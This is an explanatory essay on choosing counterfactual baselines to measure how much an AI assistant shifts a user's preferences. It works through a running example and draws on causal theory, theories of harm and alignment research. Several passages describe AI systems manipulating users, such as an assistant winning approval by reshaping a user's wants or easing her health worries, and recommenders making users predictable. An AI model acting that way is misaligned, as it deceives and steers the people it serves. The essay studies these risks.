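# What a person's preferences would have become without AI: choosing and estimating the counterfactual baseline

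## The question and the ideas needed to state it

People who use an AI system for months or years come to want different things, and the system may cause some of that change. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what a person would have wanted without the AI. Researchers use these baselines to judge how much an AI system has influenced someone, and some propose building them into the systems.

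Suppose a user named Nadia starts using an AI assistant in January to draft her emails, plan her weeks and talk through job offers. We describe what she wants from work by the weight she puts on income against free time, where 0 means only free time counts and 1 means only income does. This weight is 0.40 in January and 0.70 by December. How much of that 0.30 increase did the assistant cause?

A shift of this size can change what she does. Nadia might have two job offers, each scored from 0 to 1 on pay and on free time. A job in another city scores 0.8 on pay and 0.3 on free time, while a local job scores 0.4 and 0.7. Each job's total is its pay score times her weight on pay, plus its free-time score times 1 minus that weight. The local job wins with her January weight, 0.58 to 0.50, and the city job wins with her December weight, 0.65 to 0.49. The two tie at a weight of 0.50, so an assistant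 that moved her weight past that point influenced her choice even if it never recommended either job.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) describe nearly the same situation. Someone has a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who would rather stay. They consult a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which lays out both sides and leaves the decision to them. The conversation can look balanced and still spend more time on one side, which may be enough to change how much weight the person gives each consideration.

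### The basic terms

A preference is whatever leads a person to value one outcome above another. This definition is loose, and representing Nadia's preference as a single number simplifies it considerably. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and these can conflict. For example, Nadia may value her evenings in general and still agree to work overtime on a Tuesday.

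Nadia's *preference path* is the sequence of preferences she holds over the year, from 0.40 in January to 0.70 in December. The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. For example, the policy determines whether the assistant brings up the extra pay or the lost weekend when Nadia mentions overtime. A *counterfactual world* is a course of events that did not happen, used for comparison with the one that did. The *baseline* is Nadia's preference path in the chosen counterfactual world, or a spread of possible paths, since nobody can say exactly how her year would have gone.

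If that world lacks the assistant's influence but keeps everything else, such as her friends, her employer, her rent and the advertisements she sees, the baseline is her *natural path*. "Natural" means only that the AI is absent, not that the path is good. The difference between the preferences she has and those she would have on the baseline is the *attributed shift*.

An attributed shift also doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a good teacher produces large ones too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object to treating any significant change of preference as manipulation.

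### Why before and after is not enough

The assistant doesn't necessarily account for all of the 0.30 change from Nadia's starting point of 0.40, because preferences also change without AI. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence of this from psychology and economics: values differ between generations, adolescents prize novelty while older adults turn towards close relationships, hunger makes people less patient, and people who have just chosen between two options often like the chosen one better afterwards. Nadia is a year older in December, and her rent may have risen or a friend may have bought a house.

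If she would have reached 0.55 without the assistant, the attributed shift is 0.15, half of what the simple comparison gives. If exhaustion would have brought her down to 0.30, the assistant accounts for a shift of 0.40, which is more than the whole visible change. If she had ended the year where she began, the assistant could still have influenced her by talking her out of a change she would otherwise have made.

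Drift of this kind can appear within half an hour. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 US adults to write advice on three dilemmas and to answer a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, three quarters of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest only read a fixed text written by AI. The readers' answers still shifted gradually towards personal interests over the three rounds. A before-and-after figure for the people who talked with a chatbot would have included that sort of drift in the apparent effect of the conversation.

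A simple before-and-after comparison is sometimes nearly right. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Among participants whom the researchers had assigned to non-personal topics, it hardly changed (20.2% to 19.0%), so the passing of a month probably explains little of the rise. The first pair of figures alone could not have shown this. Because the comparison group also used ChatGPT every day, its figures show what happened over a month of different conversations, and a month without AI might have had a different result.

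*Recommender systems*, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees, infer preferences from behaviour and keep updating their estimates. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether the system has learned more about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. If the assistant estimated Nadia's weight from her requests, some of her 0.30 could come from a bad guess in January.

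### What a baseline is for

Researchers use baselines to measure an AI's influence, to limit that influence, and to supply the preferences by which to judge the AI's help. They often use one baseline for more than one of these purposes, although each has different requirements.

When the baseline is used for measurement, it only describes what would have happened without the AI, so nobody has to think that 0.55 would have been a good place for Nadia to end up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that a claim of influence raises the question "relative to what?", and they answer by comparing the person's preferences with how these would have evolved without the system. In Nadia's case, the comparison can wait until December. It requires one good estimate of where she would have been by then, and an error of 0.10 in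 that estimate produces an error of 0.10 in the result. An average over many people is enough if the aim is to learn how the assistant affects its users in general.

A limit has to work during the year, while the assistant is still choosing what to do. Kanwal and Tran propose two caps on the gap between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a reference policy. One limits the gap at any moment, and the other limits the sum of the gaps over the period. To apply them to Nadia, designers need to forecast her preferences both with and without the assistant.

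Mistakes also do a different kind of damage here. Suppose the designers skip the forecast and use 0.40 as the baseline all year. In April Nadia has a child and, for her own reasons, wants more income. Each increase in that preference then counts against the assistant, which can improve its score by persuading her to want less. This is *interference*, the prevention of changes that the AI did not cause. A forecast that is too high instead leaves the assistant room to push her preference up without exceeding any cap.

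If the assistant secures the city job for Nadia, that is good help by her December weight but not by her January weight. Judging by the January weight may hold her to wants she would have outgrown, a failure known as *lock-in*. Judging by the December weight allows the assistant to earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this second problem with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by easing her worries about her health, and she really is satisfied at the end.

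The natural path offers a middle option, which is to judge the assistant by the weight Nadia would have had in December without it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a training method of this kind, which scores an AI's actions as if people's preferences had followed the course they would take under some default action. An AI scored this way gains nothing by steering preferences, so it has no *control incentive* over them.

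The exact baseline figure hardly matters for the choice between Nadia's two jobs. The city job was good help if the baseline is above 0.50, and was not if it is below. Whether the baseline is the right standard matters much more here than in measurement, because here it determines what counts as good for her.

An assistant can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive to influence something is different from having no influence on it. An assistant scored using Nadia's natural path might still shift her by the full 0.30 as a by-product of talking about salaries. Another might stay within the strictest cap but get her the wrong job.

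### Where the question arose

The worry that AI changes people's preferences began with recommender systems. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms selecting content to maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable, because it is easier to choose content that predictable users will click on. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a feedback loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour shapes preferences, so a system that nudges behaviour can end up changing preferences.

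It was less clear whether this was already happening. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a bolder version of the argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. zdgroff accepted the argument in principle but doubted that existing algorithms could do this, because any gain from altering people would be too small to detect amid noise and the larger gain from showing them what they already liked. To find out, zdgroff suggested giving a recommender to one group and withholding it from a second, which would serve as the baseline, then placing both in the same environment and checking whether the first group had become more predictable.

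In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure to address this worry. Before releasing a recommender, its designers should estimate how it would shift users' preferences, compare that with how those preferences would have changed anyway, and perhaps train the system to keep the difference small. Carroll and colleagues also conceded that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

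Carroll and colleagues called the changes they were willing to trust "safe shifts", and noted that choosing them corresponds to choosing a baseline in research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies penalties that grow as the world departs from a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make, and so has a reason to prevent them. Nadia's designers had the same problem with their fixed 0.40. The natural alternative is the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing.

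The question now extends to the AI assistants people use every day. About a quarter of people report using AI for emotional support, according to figures Shi and colleagues cite, and a person who brings a quarrel or a job offer to an assistant reveals far more than a viewing history does. The original argument about recommenders also depended on an incentive, because the recommender gained clicks by changing its users. Rahman and colleagues gave their models a prompt that named no values and forbade them to recommend a decision, but people who talked with the models still moved further towards personal interests than people who only read. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, but it showed that a shift can occur without an instruction to persuade.

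### Three difficulties

Anyone who wants to split Nadia's 0.30 must first choose which world without this assistant to compare against. She might have used a rival product, asked her sister, or decided alone, and each alternative gives a different attributed shift. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice open. They suggest that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings, while an educational system might be better compared with a human tutor.

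Nobody can observe the path Nadia's preferences would have taken without the assistant, because she lives through the year only once, with it. Data from people who didn't use the assistant can help estimate that path, but they give only averages. Even the preferences she does have must be inferred from what she says and does. Partly for this reason, Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

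Even if we knew a person's natural path exactly, we could still doubt whether it is the right standard to judge by. Imagine that Nadia's natural path stays at 0.40 because her relatives have always told her that earning money is a man's business. If an assistant brought her to 0.70, the shift attributed to it would be large enough to exceed almost any cap, yet the change might have done her good. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate in cases like this, where discrimination, addiction or violence has shaped the path a person is already on.

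## Other influences on a person, and changes that would have come anyway

Nadia's natural path leaves out the assistant but keeps everyone and everything else that affects her. Readers may take "natural" to mean something more, such as the preferences she would have if nobody interfered, or the ones she would call her own. The word can mean at least four things here, and each gives a different baseline.

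### Four meanings of "natural"

Suppose Nadia comes to enjoy swimming in cold water. She might have picked this up from a friend who took her along, from an advertisement for wetsuits, or from a search engine that ranked an article about cold water first when she looked up how to sleep better.

If "natural" means *uninfluenced*, Nadia's taste isn't natural whichever way she acquired it, since the friend is as much an influence as the advertisement. Removing all three influences wouldn't make it natural either, because somebody taught her to swim and somebody gave her the idea that people do it for pleasure. Hunger and tiredness might count as natural, but a hungry person usually wants the food she grew up with. A baseline of uninfluenced preferences would therefore contain almost nothing, and certainly no preference about how much income to give up for an evening off.

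"Natural" can also mean *statistically usual*. In this sense, whether Nadia's taste for winter swimming is natural depends on how many people in her town share it, regardless of whether she got it from an advertisement or her oldest friend. We could instead ask whether the way she acquired it is usual, and then friends, advertisements and search engines would all qualify, since people often get ideas from them. But what counts as usual changes with people's habits. Once most people talk to an AI every day, its influence is usual too, and a baseline of usual preferences includes the influence it was supposed to help us detect.

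A third meaning is *self-directed*. If Nadia's friend invited her once and she went back because she liked it, the taste is her own in this sense, but it may not be if the friend mocked her until she gave in. A taste prompted by an advertisement, a search result or an AI assistant can be self-directed in the same way. Self-direction may well be what people care about most, but it doesn't tell us which world to compare with, because it depends on how an influence worked and not on where it came from.

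The last meaning is *free of AI*. The friend meets this standard unless a chatbot suggested the outing. The search engine probably doesn't, since machine learning helps to rank its results, and the advertisement may not, because similar software selected it for Nadia. But the natural path removes only her assistant, so it keeps all three ways of discovering cold water. Whether to remove other AI systems as well is part of choosing the counterfactual world.

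### Wants that other people create

Removing the assistant from the baseline but keeping advertisers may seem too lenient on advertisers. Economists have long argued about their influence. In *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1998), first published in 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treated higher production as urgent. The standard answer was that people want the goods. Galbraith objected that the process that satisfies these wants also creates many of them, which he called the "dependence effect". People want what they see their neighbours have bought, and firms advertise, at a cost he put at about 110 billion dollars for 1987.

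Galbraith thought a want could be worth satisfying even if its origin was strange. He imagined a man whom demons gave a new passion every morning, for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. It would make sense to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith concluded that where demand would not exist without contrivance, "its utility or urgency, *ex contrivance*, is zero."

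Galbraith argues from a counterfactual baseline. He imagines a world without the advertising for a product, finds that people there don't want it, and infers that supplying it isn't urgent. He draws a conclusion about what the want is worth from a premise about where it came from.

In a 1961 reply to Galbraith, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), Friedrich Hayek agreed that suppliers can create wants but denied that this makes those wants worth little. He thought that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with himself", to use Galbraith's phrase, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, sometimes employing writers to do it. Literature would therefore be worth little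 if wants lost their value by being created by a supplier.

The example fits Galbraith's objection well, because writers do create the want that they satisfy. It shows that origin alone can't make a want worthless, but not that learned wants are generally worth satisfying. A taste for novels and a taste for a fourth brand of breakfast cereal may have similar origins, so to rank them we would have to look at what reading and cereal do for people.

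Galbraith still has a good, narrower point. He imagines a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians do need beds, but full wards don't prove that the town benefits from having the doctor. Similarly, if the assistant talks Nadia into caring more about income and then finds her a better-paid job, her satisfaction is real, but it is poor evidence that the assistant improved her life.

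Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. Every producer tries to influence what people want, but the result also depends on what other producers do and on much else. This includes the example of other consumers, which he thought far more powerful than pressure from any one firm. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants.

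That concession matters more for an assistant than for a soap manufacturer. Nadia may see an advertisement for a few seconds, with a competitor's next to it, whereas she talks to the same assistant every day and tells it about her job offers. Even so, the evidence so far suggests that assistants influence people's preferences rather than determine them, since the extra shift Rahman and colleagues found after chatbot conversations soon faded.

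### Many possible paths without the AI

If many uncoordinated influences shape a person, removing one leaves the others to interact, and their combined effect may be impossible to predict. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to observe several runs of the same history. They built a website where 14,341 people, most recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download unknown songs by unknown bands. Each of their two experiments offered 48 songs.

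The researchers assigned participants at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, and every download count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

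Different songs became popular in different worlds. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of downloads in each world and averaged the differences between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 8% of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, which average 4. For comparison, they randomly split the people who had seen no counts into two halves, a thousand times, and measured the differences between the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and the gap was larger in the second experiment. Popular songs also took a bigger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing alone.

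Quality still had some effect, since the songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the listeners, however much more, would not have removed the unpredictability, because it came from the process itself. They also noted that only one history is ever observed outside an experiment.

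For Nadia, this suggests that there may be no single path she would have followed without the assistant. Perhaps her office would have been talking about a colleague's promotion, or about a colleague who quit to travel. Suppose three paths are equally likely and end the year at weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Her actual weight is 0.70, so the attributed shift is 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. The average baseline is 0.55, the figure used earlier, but using only the average would miss that on one path in three she ends below 0.50 and would still prefer the local job offer.

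The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it recorded downloads during one visit to a website, and a chart can vary a great deal while each listener's taste stays the same. But the mechanism carries over: people respond to one another, and small early differences grow. Salganik and colleagues expected this effect to be stronger in real markets, where critics, marketing and the media also play a part. The spread is presumably narrower for preferences that depend less on other people. For example, it is probably easier to forecast how Nadia likes her coffee than how much she thinks a person her age should earn.

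### When a friend would have done the same

The next difficulty arises even if we know exactly what would have happened. Suppose Nadia's weight on income is still 0.40 at the end of September. In early October the assistant persuades her to care more about money, and the weight rises to 0.70. Her friend Marta was planning to make the same case at the start of November and would have succeeded, but by then Nadia already agrees, so Marta has no need to make it.

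Marta's influence counts as part of the natural path, so the baseline is 0.40 in October and 0.70 from November. The shift attributed to the assistant is 0.30 for a month and then zero. Anyone who checks only in December will find no effect from the assistant, even though it did all the persuading.

Part of the answer is to look at the whole path of Nadia's preferences. Either of the caps that Kanwal and Tran propose would count October's departure from the baseline, which could matter a great deal. If Nadia had to answer both job offers by October 31, she took the city job with a weight of 0.70 but would have taken the local one with a weight of 0.40. In that case, her preferences in December match her baseline exactly, but she lives in a different city because of the assistant.

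Now suppose she had no decision to make in October, so the month's difference had no lasting effect. It still seems wrong to deny that the assistant changed her mind.

Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines it as a case where two causal routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and the other is prevented from operating. In *overdetermination*, both routes operate and either would have been enough, as when Marta and the assistant both convince Nadia on the same evening. Both cases are problems for the *but-for test*, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes it as perhaps the test of causation that courts use most in tort cases, which concern compensation for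 wrongs.

Without the assistant, Nadia's weight would still be 0.70 in December because of Marta, so by the but-for test the assistant did not cause it. By the same test, Marta did not cause it either, since removing only her also changes nothing. An attributed shift is the but-for test expressed as a number, so it is zero whenever the person would have had the same preferences without the AI.

### Finding the cause that operated

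*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013), which dates back to 2001, proposed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event on a particular occasion. It describes a situation using variables and equations that give each variable's value from the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition to three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have happened, and the cause must include nothing unnecessary. There must also be some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the cause, the outcome does not happen.

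In Halpern's main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Nadia's case has the same structure. The assistant persuades Nadia if it makes its case. Marta persuades Nadia if Marta is ready to make her own case and the assistant has not already succeeded. Nadia has the higher weight in December if either of them persuades her.

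| | What happened | Assistant says nothing | Assistant says nothing, Marta's persuading held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant makes its case | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marta is ready to make hers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant persuades Nadia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marta persuades Nadia | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Higher weight in December | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column shows the but-for test, under which the outcome does not change. In the last column, we hold fixed the fact that Marta did not persuade Nadia. The higher weight then disappears when the assistant is silent, so the assistant was a cause. Marta was not a cause, because without her the assistant still persuades Nadia, whichever other variables we hold fixed.

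The result depends on the two lines that record who did the persuading. In a cruder model with only the assistant's case, Marta's readiness and the December weight, the assistant and Marta have identical roles. Halpern likewise points out that a model cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy if it leaves out whose stone hit the bottle. So anyone applying this to a real user needs some record of how she changed her mind. That may be easier to get than a forecast of what her friends would have said next month, since the conversations with the assistant exist and Marta's speech never took place.

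The cause is less clear when both routes operate. Suppose Marta and the assistant each make a case on the same evening that would have been enough on its own to change Nadia's preference. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each is a cause of the change. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it, because Nadia would have stayed at 0.40 only if both had been absent. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started. He adds that each becomes a full cause again if the model distinguishes a fire started by both from a fire started by only one.

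In cases like these, a researcher can't divide a person's change among the influences on her by removing them one at a time, because the attributed shifts don't sum to the total change. On the evening when Marta and the assistant both persuade Nadia, removing either one makes no difference, so each gets an attributed shift of zero for a change of 0.30. If instead Nadia would have changed her mind only after hearing the case from both, removing either one undoes the whole change, so each gets 0.30 and the sum is twice the actual change.

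Actual causation doesn't replace the baseline, however. The last column of the table describes a world that would never have occurred, since Marta is ready to persuade Nadia and inexplicably fails. Using it as the baseline would give a difference of 0.30, but only by disabling a friend who belongs to Nadia's natural path. The zero for December correctly describes how much difference the assistant made to where she ended up. Whether it manipulated her on the way depends on what it said in October, and Marta's plans are irrelevant to that.

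### If the change was bad for her

The same puzzle appears in the theory of harm. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Suppose that Nadia's well-being in December is 5 out of 10 with her new outlook and would have been 8 with her old one. Leaving October aside, the account implies that the assistant did her no harm, because Marta would have brought her to 5 anyway.

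Critics regard pre-emption as one of the most serious objections to the account. In a much-discussed example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, which few people can believe.

Some defenders accept such verdicts, at least where an act prevents something worse. If a man chokes someone but would otherwise have torn off that person's arms, perhaps the choking did no harm overall. This is hard to accept if the man could also have walked away. Similarly, suppose an assistant gave Nadia a slanted comparison of the two jobs, and would otherwise have tried a more slanted one. We can hardly say the milder version did her no harm, since the assistant could have given her a fair one.

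Others repair the account with a better theory of causation. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an act harms someone if the person ends up below some *default* level of well-being and the act, compared with some alternative, caused the worse outcome in place of a better one. They use actual causation for the second condition, which resolves the cannonball case and Marta's. On this account, the assistant harmed Nadia if the default is 8, her level with her old outlook, but not if it is 5.

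Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They suggest that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he can't. In Nadia's case, using her natural path as the default doesn't help. On that path Marta persuades her and she ends at 5, so she is not below the default and we again conclude that she was not harmed. To find harm, we need another standard, such as what a user is entitled to expect from an assistant.

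They also separate harm from *strict harm*, which further requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. If Marta would have pushed Nadia into a job that left her at 3, the assistant harmed Nadia relative to a default of 8, but did not strictly harm her. Its developer could then argue that the harm was justified, though that defence would be weak if the assistant knew nothing of Marta's plans.

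*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, gives a rival formal definition, which compares what an agent did with a default *action* and can be limited to effects along chosen causal paths. Under this definition, a thief who steals some golf clubs can count as harming their owner even if a second thief was waiting to take them. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition offers no principled way to choose the paths. They also point out that an agent who takes the default action can never count as doing harm, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Similarly, an assistant whose default is to present both sides of a question would never count as doing harm by giving balanced answers, however much they influenced people.

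The philosopher Neil Feit keeps the original account and adds that several events can harm a person together, even if none of them does so alone. The heart attack and the cannonball jointly harm Batman, who would have been better off with neither. This fits the evening when Marta and the assistant both speak. It works less well for pre-emption, because Marta's speech in November never happened and so can't have harmed Nadia. We would have to substitute something that did exist, perhaps Marta's intention to speak. *Plural harm* gives general reasons to doubt that the approach solves either problem. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* offers another repair. It traces the trouble to judging every act by the same criterion, and gives priority to the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises.

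All of these proposals assume that we know what would have happened otherwise. Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that they would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022) that if physical processes involve chance, then on the standard theory of counterfactuals almost any event could count as anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They conclude that avoiding this result requires a theory that lets us ignore atypical possibilities.

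Probabilities partly solve this problem for measurement, though they produce odd figures. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Marta would have persuaded Nadia and a 20% chance that Nadia would have stayed at 0.40. Nadia's expected weight in December without the assistant is then 0.64, so the expected attributed shift is 0.06. It is sensible to average this figure over thousands of users, but it doesn't match any possible outcome for Nadia, because the assistant either moved her by 0.30 or made no difference to where she ended the year.

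## Which world counts as the world without the AI

Someone who could forecast Nadia's friends perfectly would still have to decide what takes the assistant's place. Her baseline so far has been a single figure, usually 0.55, without a description of the world it comes from. At least five worlds could serve as the baseline, and her weight on income at the end of the year is different in each. The figures for these worlds are invented and do not involve Marta.

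### Five candidate worlds

If only the assistant is removed, Nadia has the same job, friends and news, thinks about her two offers without a replacement tool, and ends the year at 0.50. If a search engine and a careers forum take the assistant's place, she ends at 0.58, because people on the forum compare salaries all day. If she keeps the assistant but it stays silent on careers, she ends at 0.45. This is lower than with no assistant because the assistant still drafts her emails and plans her weeks, and she gets used to having free evenings. With a rival company's assistant, she ends at 0.68. If no one has AI, her colleagues, employer and newspaper do without it too, and she ends at 0.42.

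| World | December weight | Attributed shift from 0.70 | Job she would prefer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant absent, all else unchanged | 0.50 | 0.20 | Neither (a tie) | What did having this assistant do to her? |
| Search engine and forum instead | 0.58 | 0.12 | City | What did it add to the tools she would otherwise have used? |
| Assistant silent on careers | 0.45 | 0.25 | Local | What did its talk about careers do? |
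| Rival's assistant | 0.68 | 0.02 | City | Did it matter which product she chose? |
| No one has AI | 0.42 | 0.28 | Local | What has AI as a whole done to her? |

Whether the assistant changed which job she prefers also depends on the choice of world. She would still have wanted the city job if she had used the forum or the rival's product instead, but not if the assistant had stayed silent or if she had lived in a world without AI.

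If Nadia is deciding whether to cancel her subscription, she should probably look at the 0.12 for the forum, since she would go there instead. Developers deciding whether the assistant should discuss careers at all need a comparison with the version that stays silent. That version resembles the inaction policy in formal work, under which the AI remains in place and always takes a "do nothing" action. A labour ministry that wants to know how AI is changing attitudes to work needs a comparison with the world in which no one has AI.

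The comparison with a rival is the easiest to misuse. If five companies' assistants all bring people like Nadia to about 0.70, each company can compare its product with a competitor's and report a shift close to zero, even though the industry as a whole has moved her by 0.28. The figure of 0.02 is the right one for deciding whether she should have bought a different product, but it is no evidence that either product is harmless.

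### Nearest worlds and interventions

The philosopher David Lewis analysed statements about what would have happened using *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true, roughly, when B holds in all of the worlds where A holds that are most similar to ours. Nadia's baseline is therefore 0.50 if she ends at 0.50 in the most similar worlds where she lacks the assistant.

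But the world most like her actual year seems to be the one with the rival's assistant, where she has much the same conversations and ends at almost the same weight. If we chose the baseline by overall resemblance, the shifts attributed to the AI would nearly always be small, because a world where the AI's absence makes no difference is more like ours than one where it does. Kit Fine raised this kind of objection in 1975. If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a catastrophe, yet a world where the wire fails and no catastrophe follows is far more like ours.

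Lewis answered by ranking the ways in which worlds can differ. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) lists his criteria in order of importance: avoiding big, widespread violations of the laws of nature, maximizing the region in which the two worlds match exactly, and avoiding small, local violations. The nearest world without the assistant therefore matches ours until just before Nadia would have installed it. A "small miracle" then stops her, perhaps a stray signal that crashes the download, and the ordinary laws take over again. Rough resemblance after that point counts for little, so the rival's product loses its advantage.

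Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives several counterexamples to this ranking and proposes that a shared fact should count towards closeness only if it has the same explanation in both worlds. Nadia's similar December weight in the world with the rival's assistant would then not count, because a different product brought it about.

Similarity also depends on what the speaker is asking. W. V. Quine asked whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in the Korean War, and thought that nothing in the world could settle the question. Lewis concluded that the context, including the speaker's practical aims, determines which possibilities to consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all contemporary accounts include some version of this idea. So Nadia, her assistant's developers and the ministry can mean different things by "without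 the assistant" and all be right.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to basing counterfactuals on similarity between worlds at all. In a passage quoted in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), he writes that counterfactuals "rest directly on the mechanisms" that produce the worlds. A researcher starts with equations like those in Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, then makes an *intervention*, which sets one variable by hand and cuts it off from its usual causes, leaving the other mechanisms and the background conditions unchanged.

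For example, Nadia may have started using the assistant because her workload had become heavy, and the workload may also have made her feel underpaid. Let workload and assistant each be 1 if present and 0 if not:

- assistant = workload
- December weight = 0.40 + 0.10 × workload + 0.20 × assistant

Both are 1 in the actual year, which gives 0.70. An intervention replaces the first line with "assistant = 0" and leaves the workload at 1, so she ends at 0.50 and the shift attributed to the assistant is 0.20.

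We could instead ask what must have been different for Nadia never to have wanted an assistant. If the first line still holds, her workload must have been light, and she ends at 0.40. The shift is now 0.30, but 0.10 of it comes from the workload. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) give a general formal account of this kind of reasoning, called *backtracking*, in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. In their numerical example, an intervention has a single result of 3, while backtracking can give 3, 3.5, 4 or many other values, depending on which background conditions we change. They regard the two methods as suited to different tasks. Backtracking is useful for diagnosing how something came about, but we need the intervention to attribute a change to the assistant.

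The accounts of Lewis and Pearl often agree. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) describes how Galles and Pearl ranked worlds by the number of local interventions it takes to turn one into another. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) reports that they also concluded that causal models without feedback loops place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's framework. But a researcher using Lewis's approach must judge which similarities matter, while one using Pearl's must list the influences on Nadia and how strong they are. Other people can check that list line by line for mistakes.

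Pearl's approach also shows that "all else unchanged" is ambiguous. It can mean that Nadia still reacts to events in her usual way, or that everything around her stays as it actually was. An intervention affects everything downstream of the variable it sets, as von Kügelgen and colleagues note, and leaves the rest alone. If losing the assistant would send Nadia to the forum, the forum is downstream, and removing the assistant gives 0.58, which is the first reading. For the second reading, 0.50, we also have to intervene to keep her off the forum.

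The baseline can also depend on why the assistant is absent. Suppose Nadia's employer pays for it and would cancel only to switch to the rival. Then the baseline is 0.68 if her employer had cancelled, but an intervention that removes only the assistant still gives 0.50. The 0.68 figure is appropriate for predicting the effect of a cancellation, and 0.50 for measuring what the assistant did.

### When the AI disappears

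A baseline also needs a date. We can remove the AI from Nadia's life today, at first use, or at birth.

If we remove the assistant today, on December 31, nothing before today changes, so Nadia is at 0.70 in both worlds and the attributed shift is zero. This comparison is still useful for deciding what she should do next, since cancelling her subscription can't undo the past year. But it doesn't measure how using the assistant over that year affected her preferences.

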